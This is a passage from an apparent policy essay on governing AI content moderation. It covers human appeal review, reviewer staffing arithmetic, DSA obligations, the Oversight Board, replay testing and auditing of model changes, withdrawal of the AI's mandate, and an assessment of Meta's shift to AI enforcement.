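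What reviewers see before they decide seems to affect their accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking factual claims did better when they saw the evidence an AI had found but not its verdict. They were right 79 per cent of the time on claims the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71 per cent without the evidence, and were no less accurate on claims the AI had misjudged. Formats that included the verdict raised accuracy more when the AI was right but lowered it more when the AI was wrong, with no overall gain.

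An appeals reviewer could likewise read the post, the rule and the user's statement before learning what the model decided. Reviewers would still be able to infer the decision, though, because they know the system removed every post in an appeals queue. A platform can hide the decision by mixing in posts that the model left up and telling reviewers that it has done so.

Reviewers also have to keep the skills the job needs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people get less practice as the system becomes more capable, which leaves them less prepared for the rare failure. A reviewer who only confirms or rejects a model's work will probably forget how to judge a post without it, so some cases should reach her with no AI input.

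The platform can test this by slipping posts with known answers into the queue and counting how many wrong removals each team catches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases the system got wrong, and making sure that overruling it doesn't hurt their careers when they have a throughput target. The second may be harder. Reversing a decision properly takes longer than approving it, so a manager who pays or promotes people by cases closed rewards them for agreeing with the system.

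### How many reviewers the promise needs

If 5 per cent of the 1,899,000 daily removals lead to an appeal, reviewers receive 94,950 cases a day. At two minutes each, these take 3,165 hours. If each person spends six hours of a shift reviewing, the platform needs about 528 people at work every day. With a five-day week, that means a staff of roughly 740, before allowing for holidays and illness. At 30 seconds a case, the platform needs 132 people a day.

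A company can therefore cut three-quarters of its appeals staff without changing its rules, its model or its promise that a person reads every appeal. An adult who reads about 240 words a minute gets through 120 in thirty seconds. That may cover the post and a line about the rule, but probably not the user's explanation as well. The reviewer has no time to look at the sister's earlier posts, ask a colleague what "Cheesehead" means to a Dutch reader, or check the wording of the policy. She can still ask herself whether the model's verdict looks reasonable, but that is when people defer to the model most.

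The record of why a verdict was wrong would also disappear, so no one could correct the pattern of errors. Thirty seconds may be plenty for an obvious error, such as a nudity filter removing a photograph of sand dunes. But two minutes isn't long for the rest. Participants in Sekwenz and colleagues' study took more than three minutes over a report, though that included writing an explanation.

More staff would not be enough if they deferred to the model. In the experiment on hard questions, people adopted wrong suggestions 61 per cent of the time. If 528 people reviewed the queue and upheld wrongful removals at that rate, they would leave about 30,500 of the 49,950 wrongly removed posts down every day.

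A mandate should allow more review time for cases with higher stakes. An appeal against a permanent ban could get fifteen minutes, while one reviewer could handle all appeals about the same picture together. The mandate should also tie the number of removals to review capacity. If the queue grows beyond what the staff can read at the agreed pace, the AI should remove fewer posts under the rules that produce most of the appeals, except where delay would put someone in danger. Otherwise the company will be tempted to shorten reviews. In the invented example, the higher threshold would need only 222 reviewers a day, so the company also has a financial interest in the choice of threshold. This is another reason for the principal to set it openly.

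### The legal minimum in Europe

Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, when it removes or demotes their posts or suspends their accounts. People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. This gives them a way to challenge missed violations, where there is no removal to appeal. For example, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a Polish post that used a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag to encourage suicide. Complaints about posts left up are in addition to the 94,950 appeals in the calculation above.

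Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars the platform from making them "solely on the basis of automated means". This rules out an appeal that only runs the model again. But it doesn't require a person to read each complaint, limit how many decisions one employee may supervise, or specify what she has to look at, so thirty seconds of attention would arguably comply.

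A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a dispute body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent of the platforms and must normally decide within 90 days. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. The platform must engage in good faith, but the body cannot impose its decision, so a user who wins may still have to go to court if the platform refuses to comply. These bodies are closer to the outside review in *Meroni* than a company's complaints desk is, but they cannot annul a decision as a court can.

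Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, but only if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing an account used to run a shop might qualify, though losing one holiday photograph probably would not. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

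Green argues that the word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who approves everything. He also notes that a right to ask for human review afterwards puts the burden on people who have already been harmed and may not know about the right. Adding such a reviewer has since become legally riskier. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a moderation score that reviewers nearly always follow might count as the decision, though a court would still have to find the effect on the user significant enough.

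### What reversal rates can show

The DSA requires platforms to publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. They must also report the outcomes of disputes before the Article 21 bodies and the share of those rulings they carried out. A reversal rate depends partly on who appeals, so it is not the same as an error rate, though readers often treat it as one.

The table shows two versions of the invented platform. Both use the same model, 53 per cent of its removals are mistakes, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

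| | Wronged users appeal more | Rule-breakers appeal more |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals appealed | 79,920 (8%) | 19,980 (2%) |
| Correct removals appealed | 15,030 (1.7%) | 74,970 (8.3%) |
| Appeals per day | 94,950 | 94,950 |
| Reversal rate | 84% | 21% |

Appealed removals may contain a higher or lower share of mistakes than removals overall. People who know they broke a rule may not appeal, but a spammer can use a script to appeal every removed post. A low reversal rate can also mean that reviewers approve whatever the model did. If the rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent after a platform halves the time reviewers spend on each case, it is more likely that reviewers are missing mistakes than that the model is making fewer.

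Cases that reach outside bodies are more heavily selected, because only persistent users get that far and the platform can give in before a ruling. In January 2021 the Oversight Board overturned Facebook in four of its first five decisions, but it had chosen those cases because they were difficult and important, so the result does not show that Facebook was wrong about 80 per cent of what it removed. Compliance rates can also mislead, because a platform can restore every post that a dispute body tells it to restore while its model keeps removing similar ones.

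To estimate the error rate, careful reviewers have to judge a random sample of removals again. Appeals are more useful for locating problems. If reversals under one rule in one language jump from one week to the next, the policy team should probably read those cases that day, whatever the overall rate.

### The Oversight Board as a court

The Oversight Board is the closest thing any large platform has to a constitutional court. Its 21 members decide cases using Meta's own rules and international human-rights law. According to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, its case decisions are binding, including expedited ones for urgent situations. Its policy recommendations are advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly.

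The Board can order the company to correct a single case, but it can change the company's wider practice only by persuasion, as it did with the breast-cancer picture. In an early case, Facebook had removed a French user's video criticising the authorities for refusing to authorise hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for Covid-19. The Board ordered the company to restore the video and recommended that it correct such claims instead of removing them. Facebook restored the video but declined to change its policy. In June 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove a sexualised deepfake video from Instagram, as MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026) reports. It also called for stronger protection for people who aren't public figures, but that part of the decision didn't bind the company.

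The Board also cannot correct many individual cases. One of its recent cases is numbered 2026-043, which suggests that it takes dozens a year, while the invented platform receives a thousand appeals every fifteen minutes. A supreme court also hears few cases, but lower courts have to follow its reasoning, and Meta has no comparable duty to make its classifiers follow the Board's.

Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, which it set up with an initial $130 million. The trust oversees the Board and confirms or removes its members. This protects members from a manager who dislikes a ruling, and the Board has criticised Meta often enough to make simple capture unlikely. But the money can run out, so the Board is still under pressure to keep Meta willing to fund it. The Board also depends on Meta for information. In 2021 it complained that the company had not told it everything about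 XCheck, a programme that exempted prominent users from some of the rules.

The Oversight Board differs most seriously from a court in that Meta determines which cases it may hear. For years, users who lost their accounts wrote to the Board's members, but its "hands were tied," writes McConnell, one of its co-chairs, in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them, he accepts, for good reason. Meta then referred one case to the Board as a pilot, and the Board published the result, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, on 4 June 2026.

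The case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, which had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed those threats only after she had complained twice through employees she knew. It then permanently disabled the account. The Board agreed with that decision but was much less satisfied with the system around it. Instagram does not temporarily suspend accounts that break its rules. Its main penalty short of a permanent ban is to block live broadcasting, which is available only to users with more than 1,000 followers. Meta had imposed this penalty on the account ten times. Two of Meta's own pages also gave different thresholds for a 30-day restriction, one of five strikes and the other of ten.

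The Board received more than 750 public comments, largely from people who had lost accounts. Many said that Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material, and some said it had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls these reports anecdotal, and they come from people who chose to comment, so they can't show how common such mistakes are.

Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta. It set out principles for the whole industry:

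- Platforms should publish the rules and thresholds for disabling accounts, with several penalties between a warning and a ban.
- Users should learn which rule they broke, whether automation or a government request played a part, and how to appeal, and should keep access to this information after losing the account.
- They should be able to give written reasons for an appeal, and platforms should give priority to human review in "edge cases".
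- Companies should report how many accounts they disable, under which rules, and in which regions and languages.
- They should share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.

The Oversight Board adds that an appeal is not effective if the platform runs "the same decision through the same automated process". This agrees with Article 20(6) of the DSA, and if Meta chose to follow it, it would also apply in countries where the DSA does not. The phrase "edge cases" leaves a gap, because if the model selects them, a user it has wrongly classified as a criminal with high confidence may never reach a person. A mandate that allows only people to make the final decision to reject an appeal would avoid this, but it would require enough staff to review those appeals.

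The Board expects to make formal recommendations in future account cases, but it still has no authority to accept appeals from users whose accounts Meta has disabled. For a body like this to work as a check, the mandate should set out its jurisdiction, so that users can appeal any sanction the AI may impose and the company cannot choose which of its own decisions are reviewed.

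## Auditing, changing and withdrawing the mandate

A company can change the AI without amending its policy. Even a review body that could hear every appeal would learn of the change only after it took effect, and only from the users it affected.

### How a mandate widens

A platform's ban on "praise for violent organisations" could stay the same for a year while its AI begins to remove tributes to dead relatives. The model's developer may have released a new version, or someone may have rewritten the prompt, which takes minutes. Neumann and colleagues point out that a new prompt still needs testing before use, including "sensitivity analyses" that measure how much verdicts change when the wording changes. But no technical barrier stops anyone from using the prompt before the results are in.

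The platform may also have switched to another developer's model, which follows that developer's instructions and has learnt a different sense of "praise". Or policy staff may have reworded an internal definition because the model applied the old one unreliably. They would probably call this a clarification, even if the new wording banned posts that the old wording allowed.

A new version may also do more than the old one. If the old model could process only text and its successor can also process video, the platform may start sending it videos that people used to judge.

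European law covers only part of this. Article 14 of the DSA, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires platforms to tell users about any significant change to their terms and conditions. The terms must also describe the tools used for moderation, but if they say only that the platform uses AI, that description stays true when the platform changes models. Article 34 comes closer to covering such a change. It requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks before they deploy a function "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. Replacing the model that judges everyone's posts would seem to qualify, but the platform first decides whether it does, and an auditor may not check that decision until months later.

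A mandate should therefore treat a new model version, set of examples, threshold, supplier, rule wording or type of content like an edit to the prompt. The AI's authority shouldn't cover the new setup until the platform has tested it and a named person has approved it.

### The replay test

One way to test a change is to replay old cases. The platform keeps a fixed set of, say, 10,000 hard cases, each with everything the system would normally receive, such as the post's text and image and the account's history. It runs the whole system on them before and after the change and lists every case whose outcome changed. Running only the model would miss a new threshold, which can change an outcome even if the model's score stays the same.

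Suppose 300 of 10,000 outcomes flip after a change to the system, or 3 per cent. If the set is a random sample of the platform's hard cases, the 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000), or about 0.3 percentage points, so the true rate for such cases is probably between 2.7 and 3.3 per cent. Some flips may be chance, so the platform should first run the old system twice on the same cases. If only 20 outcomes differ between those runs, the change probably caused most of the 300 flips, but if 250 differ, 300 is only slightly more than the platform would expect without any change.

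The total doesn't show whether the system has acquired a new rule. If 150 posts that used to stay up now come down, and 150 others do the reverse, a chart of removal rates won't show the change. Flips can also be concentrated in one kind of post. Suppose the set contains 50 tributes to dead fighters, and 40 of them go from permitted to removed, when a flip rate of 3 per cent would produce only one or two. The new version is in effect applying a rule that calling a dead member brave counts as praise. If the policy team adopts that rule, it should tell users. If not, the engineers have to fix the system and run the test again.

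Software can sort the flips by topic, language and direction, but people have to read them. At ten minutes each, 300 cases take 50 hours. Two people working six hours a day would finish in about four days, which is a manageable workload for a platform with a billion posts a day.

Small groups need more cases than a random sample provides. If 200 of the 10,000 cases are in Amharic and 30 of those flip, the rate is 15 per cent with a margin of about five points. This shows that the change affects Amharic speakers more than others, though not precisely how much more. (If the platform adds extra Amharic cases, it has to weight the overall figure to allow for them.)

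The test can't detect changes in cases the set doesn't contain. When a war starts, posts about a new armed group or a new slur have no counterpart among last year's cases. The set also lacks easy posts, so the test can't show whether a new version misreads pictures that never caused trouble before. Adding 10,000 ordinary posts would help, but even if none of them flipped, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 0.03 per cent, which is 300,000 posts a day on the invented platform. The test also misses mistakes that both versions make, because they don't produce a flip.

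The set can also become less useful over time. If engineers can see the cases, they may adjust the prompt until those particular flips disappear. A separate team should therefore hold some cases back and add recent ones every month. The platform can cover some new topics by running the new version alongside the old one for a fortnight, with only the old one's verdicts taking effect.

### What the DSA requires

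A company that runs its own replay test also grades it, so outsiders need information of their own, and the DSA gives them a good deal of it.

| Article | Main duty | Gap for an AI moderator |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Describe moderation tools in the terms; enforce the terms diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard to fundamental rights | Arguably no duty to publish the prompt |
| 15 | Report the purposes, accuracy, possible error rate and safeguards of automated moderation | The platform produces the figures |
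| 17 | Give users a reason for each restriction, and say whether automation played a part | No need to identify the model version |
| 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks every year, including risks to free expression, and reduce them | The platform assesses itself |
| 36 | Act on a serious threat to public security or health if the Commission requires it | The quickest measures may affect lawful speech |
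| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | The platform chooses the auditor |
| 40 | Explain algorithms to regulators and give data to vetted researchers | Research must concern systemic risks in the EU |

Articles 34 to 37 and researchers' access under Article 40 apply only to the largest services. Those services must also report every six months and break down their accuracy figures by language, but only for the official languages of the member states. These don't include Arabic or Amharic, so a platform could comply fully without publishing a figure like the 77 per cent for wrongly deleted Arabic posts.

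Figures for such languages would also need to be interpreted with care. York and McSherry cite research by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, which found errors and bias in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies hired few annotators who spoke them. An error rate measured against such labels can be lower than the true rate.

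### What an outside auditor needs

Kayyali notes that platforms have often refused to give details of their automation or made misleading statements about it, so an auditor can't rely on their descriptions. The auditor needs every prompt and the dates when it was in use, the model version behind each decision, the history of the thresholds, logs of what the system received and did, and error rates by language with the samples used to calculate them. She can then run a replay test on cases of her own choosing.

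European law entitles her to most of this. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for DSA audits, the platform must give the auditor access to its data, computer systems, test environments, staff and subcontractors. She may independently reproduce the platform's accuracy figures and test the live system, including with posts designed to defeat it. She chooses her samples without interference from the platform and must consider minorities where relevant. The regulation also treats an error in the test environment as a possible misstatement by the company, which is sensible because a platform could show her a copy of its moderator that behaves better than the live one.

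The audit is weaker on standards, because the auditor bases her criteria on benchmarks that the platform supplies. If the platform sets a lax target for wrongful removals and meets it, she can criticise the target and still conclude "positive with comments". The DSA bars fees that depend on the result and excludes auditors who have recently sold the platform other services on the same matters, but the platform still picks and pays her. A mandate that fixes error ceilings in advance would give her a firmer standard to audit against.

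Companies object that prompts and thresholds are trade secrets. The concern is reasonable, since a competitor could quickly copy a prompt that experts spent months refining. But auditors have to keep what they learn confidential, and a platform can remove trade secrets from the published report as long as regulators receive the full version. When vetted researchers request data, the platform has 15 days to object that access would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide suitable data.

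The DSA also lets a platform object that it doesn't have the data. A company that rents its model from a developer could truthfully say this about the developer's hidden instructions. The mandate should therefore exclude suppliers whose contracts bar the auditor from seeing prompts and records of changes.

The other common objection is that disclosure helps people evade the rules. Neumann and colleagues mention this as a reason some moderators might keep their prompts private. But people already evade rules without reading any prompt. The European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, said in November 2025 that threat actors imply things "instead of explicitly stating" them. The newsletter writer fackel quotes the passage in *The EU's 1st Report on 'Systemic Risks' under the Digital Services Act*.

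Some secrecy is still justified. The Board's report mentions software that detects emojis used as code for selling drugs, and publishing a list of those emojis would mainly help dealers see which ones to replace. That list can go to the auditor alone. But the rule that calling a dead fighter brave counts as praise should be public, so that mourners can comply with it.

### What audits and enforcement have shown

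Some audits have been blunt, though mostly on other subjects. In the 2026 round, the auditor FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age verification and found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). The DSA lets a company decline an auditor's recommendation if it explains why and describes any alternative measures, so a bad audit changes little until a regulator acts on it. Scott and Jahangir, who wrote before all the 2026 reports were out, add that the reports don't address whether companies actually keep users safe.

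By early December 2026 the Commission had made 20 preliminary findings of a breach and fined three companies: AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) explains that the fine on X concerned its blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. Since AliExpress and Temu are marketplaces, the three cases are not much of a guide to how the Commission would judge a model that misreads a rule about speech. The Commission declined to release its decision on X, partly to protect companies' commercial interests, and the public could read it only because the U.S. House of Representatives published it.

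Two recent actions against Meta concern moderation more directly. On 30 November the Commission gave Meta four months to carry out promises that the Commission had made legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Users will be able to reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Those who appeal will get a text box to explain why and can attach up to three files.

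The Commission opened that case in April 2024, so users will have waited almost three years for a text box in which to submit an explanation. The box is a real improvement, since reviewers will be able to consider what users write. But a platform may replace its model several times in three years, so a regulator working at this speed will often examine a system that no longer exists.

On 3 December the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, millions of which had produced billions of impressions in the EU. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* says the findings focus on Meta's risk assessment and its measures to reduce the risk. Meta can still contest the findings, but if they stand, they will show that regulators can use Articles 34 and 35 against a pattern of missed violations as well as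 against single decisions.

Much about the wider effect is unknown. Quaritsch (2026), in *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?*, reviewed elections in Romania, Germany and Poland and concluded that outsiders still knew too little about the platforms to judge whether their measures were sufficient. Scott (2026), in *The EU’s Online Safety Moonshot Is Losing Altitude*, blames slow national governments for part of the disappointment, and notes that the EU's privacy law took at least five years to bring much visible change.

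Methods for auditing language models are also unsettled. Meta has given the Oversight Board early, confidential access to its new enforcement system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026), the Board asks the public how to test and audit such systems, which suggests that there is no accepted procedure yet.

### Keeping the power to withdraw

Suppose an audit finds the invented platform's model faulty, and the principal wants people to take over the decisions behind its 1,899,000 daily removals. At two minutes a post, this would take 10,550 people a day, or a staff of about 14,800. If the platform has kept only its 740 appeals reviewers and can train 500 more a month, it will need about 28 months to reach that number. Until then it has to choose between the faulty model and very little moderation, and it will almost certainly keep the model.

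A company can lose the ability to withdraw the mandate without ever deciding to make it permanent. It dismisses reviewers because the model now does their work. Contractors close offices, and training manuals go out of date. The withdrawal clause is still there, but nobody can use it. The dismissed reviewers may also have been the people who labelled the replay cases, read the flips and decided the appeals, in which case the company also loses its best way of noticing that it should stop the model.

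Managers have little reason to prevent this. Checkstep's *who watches the automated watchmen* argues that no team would volunteer to undo automation that had just cleared a huge backlog, and that no leadership would approve if one did. Checkstep sells moderation services, so it benefits if automation seems permanent, but its account of the incentives is believable.

Since no platform will pay 14,000 people to stand by, it can make the mandate withdrawable in parts. If one rule in one language accounts for 2 per cent of removals, about 211 reviewers a day could take it over, and some of them could come from other queues. For larger failures, the platform can fall back on software, such as the previous model or the current one restricted to spam, known abuse images and threats. A platform that rents its model has to make sure the supplier will keep the old version available, while one that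 uses an open-weight model can keep a copy itself.

A fallback that nobody has tried may not work. Several times a year, the platform should switch the AI off for one rule in one language for a day, without warning the operations team, and record the backlog and the mistakes. For rules on urgent threats, it should leave the AI on and run the fallback alongside it, so that the drill puts nobody at risk.

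The mandate should also expire, perhaps after a year, unless the principal renews it after reading the results of the replay tests, error samples and drills. It would then end by default, so nobody would have to win an argument for stopping it. But if the platform can't function without the AI, the principal will renew the mandate whatever the results.

Someone also needs the authority to stop the system between renewals. Article 41 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to have a compliance team that is independent of operations, and the company can't remove the head of that team without the approval of its management body. The head may raise concerns and warn the management body, but the article doesn't give them the power to stop a system. A mandate could allow the head to immediately suspend the AI's power under any rule, and require the management body to give written reasons before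 restoring it. Since the management body could still overrule the head, an outside body such as a court or an independent regulator should also be able to order a suspension.

### When governments reach for the controls

Anyone who can correct an AI moderator can also misuse it. To get thousands of contractors to remove criticism of a minister, a government had to get an instruction into their training manuals, which could leak, as oDesk's did. With policy-as-prompt, adding one sentence to the prompt might be enough, and few people would need to see it.

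The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* warns that AI could become "a conduit for indirect state control" if regulators' demands dictate how companies design it. It adds that platforms may offer or withhold AI moderation features to influence regulation. For example, a company might promise a minister quicker removals in return for a less strict law, and neither side would have much reason to disclose the deal.

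ECNL (2025), a European centre for non-profit law, cites the UN Human Rights Committee's position that governments should never restrict speech to silence criticism of themselves. It adds that automated systems often lack the transparency needed to show that a restriction was lawful, necessary and proportionate. A user whose post has been removed can't easily tell whether the cause was a ministry, a badly worded prompt or an ordinary mistake.

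The DSA's crisis power shows how a law can limit this danger without removing it. Under Article 36, the Commission can require the largest platforms to act against a serious threat to public security or health, on the recommendation of the Board for Digital Services. The measures must be strictly necessary and may last three months, extendable by up to three more. The Commission must publish its decision. The platform chooses the specific measures, which prevents the Commission from dictating a prompt. But the platform could be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* estimates at more than €12 billion for Meta. A platform facing such a fine may well lower its removal thresholds and accept the loss of lawful posts.

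Governments can also press for less enforcement. Scott reports that the Trump administration and its allies in Congress call the DSA an illegitimate attack on Americans' free speech. Quaritsch reports that the administration has threatened trade retaliation if the EU fines platforms. If the Commission gave way, it might drop a justified case against a faulty system as readily as a case that overreached.

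York and McSherry recommend that lawmakers not dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular expression. This needn't rule out audits. A regulator can ask how many Amharic posts a platform wrongly removes, and require it to remove fewer, without telling it which opinions to leave up. This separation is less clear for categories such as disinformation, because demanding "better results" implies a view about which claims are false.

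For the same reason, an outside body that can suspend the AI should not be able to edit its prompt or add to its rules. Suspension can still be abused. A government might want the AI suspended before an election so that threats against its opponents stay up. The suspending body should therefore be independent of ministers and publish its reasons.

The DSA requires platforms to count the formal orders they receive from national authorities, but that count doesn't include an informal call from a minister's office. A mandate can require the platform to log every official request that leads to a change in a prompt, threshold or topic list, and to show the log to the auditor, but it can't force a frightened company to record the call. The replay test offers some protection if its set includes posts that criticise many different governments. If 35 of the 40 posts mocking one country's president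 flip to "remove" after an update, reviewers will know which country to ask about, even if nobody recorded the call.

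## Judging a real mandate: Meta's move to AI enforcement

One real document comes close to a mandate for an AI moderator: Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), dated 19 March. In it the company makes four promises:

- Meta's experts write the policies, train and evaluate the AI systems, and measure how well they perform.
- The Community Standards do not change as part of the move.
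- Enforcement becomes "AI-first" only when the technology has consistently done better than existing systems "in all of our tests".
- People make the final decision when a user appeals against the loss of an account.

If Meta means the promise about tests literally, one bad result in one language is enough to delay the transition. But Meta chooses and grades the tests, and it has published neither a list of them nor full results. It also doesn't define how much of the work AI must do before enforcement counts as AI-first.

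Meta says it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the model once it consistently does better than current methods. This treats the experienced reviewers' decisions as correct, which is reasonable for scams but not for hard cases like the sister's tribute to her dead brother. The test also becomes easier to pass if Meta dismisses reviewers and the rest have to hurry, because its current methods get worse.

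The promise about appeals has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker one, from its announcement of the plan, Meta (2026) said only that people would "continue to play a key role" in decisions such as appeals over disabled accounts. Meta could keep that promise by having a person check one appeal in fifty.

Meta's promise not to change the Community Standards is also narrower than it sounds. On the day it described the new system, Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would remove content about QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose anti-fascist one, when "content-level threat signals" accompany it. This doesn't break the promise, because the AI wasn't the reason for the change. But the announcement doesn't define a threat signal. Unless Meta's internal guidance does, the model that applies the rule will have to decide what counts as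 one.

### The early tests

Meta backed the plan with results from early tests. The table lists the main ones, along with what a reader would need to judge them.

| Meta's claim | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The AI found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught | How many attempts it missed, and how many honest messages it blocked |
| It caught twice as much sexual solicitation as reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes as a rate | What the rate is a share of |
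| It cut user reports of impersonated celebrities by over 80% | How many fans, parodists and namesakes lost accounts |
| It recognised an account takeover from a new location, a changed password and an edited profile | How often the same signs come from a user on holiday |
| It cut views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7% | How many lawful advertisers it stopped |

Only the claim about solicitation covers mistakes, and its meaning depends on a missing detail, which is what the mistake rate is a share of. Suppose reviewers correctly removed 100 posts and wrongly removed 10. If the rate is a share of removals, a model that catches 200 violations with a 60 per cent lower rate wrongly removes about eight posts, so users are better off. If the rate is a share of the permitted posts examined, and the model examines ten times as many of them as the reviewers did, wrongful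 removals rise from 10 to 40.

These tests mostly concern fraud, impersonation and solicitation, where people largely agree on what breaks the rules. They are decent evidence for letting AI handle scams, which Meta describes as work suited to the technology, but they provide almost no evidence about threats, hate speech or praise for violent organisations, where a model is most likely to end up making the rules.

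Meta also says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. It gave no accuracy figures by language, and a system can cover a language but still judge posts in it badly.

### The rollout as reporters and staff describe it

The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that Meta planned to send more than 90 per cent of review requests for some types of content to language models by the end of the year, according to The Decoder. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that the plan also covers advertisements. The Financial Times put the expected savings at billions of dollars a year. Meta disputed that cost was the motive and pointed to quality. One insider said that the models still removed harmless posts or quietly showed them to fewer people, and that there was too little oversight for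 such a fast rollout.

Language models had already taken over about half of these requests in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's March 2026 text, which said that it was "experimenting" with more advanced systems and would deploy them over the next few years. The models may have passed every test in the areas they took over. Or Meta may not count these reviews as AI-first enforcement, in which case its main condition applies to less of the work than a reader would assume.

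The Financial Times also reported that Meta had been using Google's model Gemini for moderation and had told staff to switch to its own new model, Muse Spark. The switch strengthens Meta's control in one respect, because no other developer's instructions will rank above Meta's in the prompt stack and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. But it also replaces Gemini's learnt interpretation of "praise" with Muse Spark's in every post the model judges. Running old cases through both models would show which posts this affects, but Meta has not published such a comparison.

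On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published anonymous accounts from several Meta employees, who described "skeleton teams". Later reports differ on how small these teams are. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that some have shrunk to half or a third of their former size, while Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026) reports two-thirds or half. One employee had tried repeatedly to reach certain teams about a problem and discovered that they no longer existed.

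The employees said the AI misunderstands context, especially outside English, and removes posts that should stay up. They also said users now find it much harder to reach someone who can reverse a decision, even if they know somebody at Meta. The journalist whose picture appeared with a bullseye over her face had relied on employees she knew to get Meta to act.

Staff are well placed to know whether a team still exists, but less so to know the error rate for a whole language, since they presumably see a lot of the cases that go wrong. Meta's accounts offer limited corroboration. ABC News' *Meta shares drop as Q2 profit declines due to legal expenses* (2026) reports that severance costs weighed on Meta's profits in the second quarter of 2026, but that doesn't show how many of the people who left were moderators.

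Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports a different complaint from some employees, who said that relying on AI had sometimes let the company draw attention away from its own contested decisions about political content. If so, Meta is using AI as an excuse, as the High Authority tried to use the Brussels agencies in *Meroni*.

### Meta's figures on mistakes

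Meta replied that claims of enforcement based on politics or advocacy were baseless. It added that in its latest tests the new systems made on average 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people when enforcing against violating content, and found 10 per cent more violations. In the reply as Harrison Dupré quotes it, Meta doesn't mention the size of the teams.

Both percentages come from Meta's internal tests. Infobae found no independent check and no description of how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. The same two numbers had appeared in the Financial Times report five months earlier. Either the later tests gave identical results or Meta was repeating old ones, and the switch to Muse Spark makes it unclear which model the percentages apply to.

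Doing better on average is also a weaker condition than the one Meta set itself in March, which was to do better in every test. Suppose reviewers make 100 mistakes, 95 in widely spoken languages and 5 in Amharic, while a model makes 77 and 10. The model makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in Amharic. It would fail Meta's condition, provided that Meta had a test for Amharic.

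Meta documents another measure, precision, more fully. Precision is the share of enforcement actions that were correct, and Meta estimates it by having people label a sample. Meta says two people may label the same item, with a third to break ties, and the measure covers most but not all of its enforcement actions. At the end of June 2026, precision was about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. If reviewers alone had been wrong in nine of every hundred removals, a 13 per cent improvement would reduce that to about eight.

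Meta had earlier said that less than 0.1 per cent of the content on the two platforms was wrongly removed in a quarter. That is compatible with one wrong action in eleven because, as on the invented platform, the percentage is a share of all content, not just of the content acted on. Users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1 per cent of 200 billion would be 200 million, though Meta says the true share was lower, without saying by how much. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for what Meta calls a very brief period.

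The precision figures combine the work of older classifiers, reviewers and language models, so we can't tell from them which does better. Meta does credit language models with one result, a fall in the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook (roughly the share of what people see that breaks the rule) from 0.10–0.11 per cent at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. A model could achieve that partly by removing more pictures overall, including permitted ones such as the Brazilian picture about breast cancer, and the report's overview has no separate precision figure for nudity.

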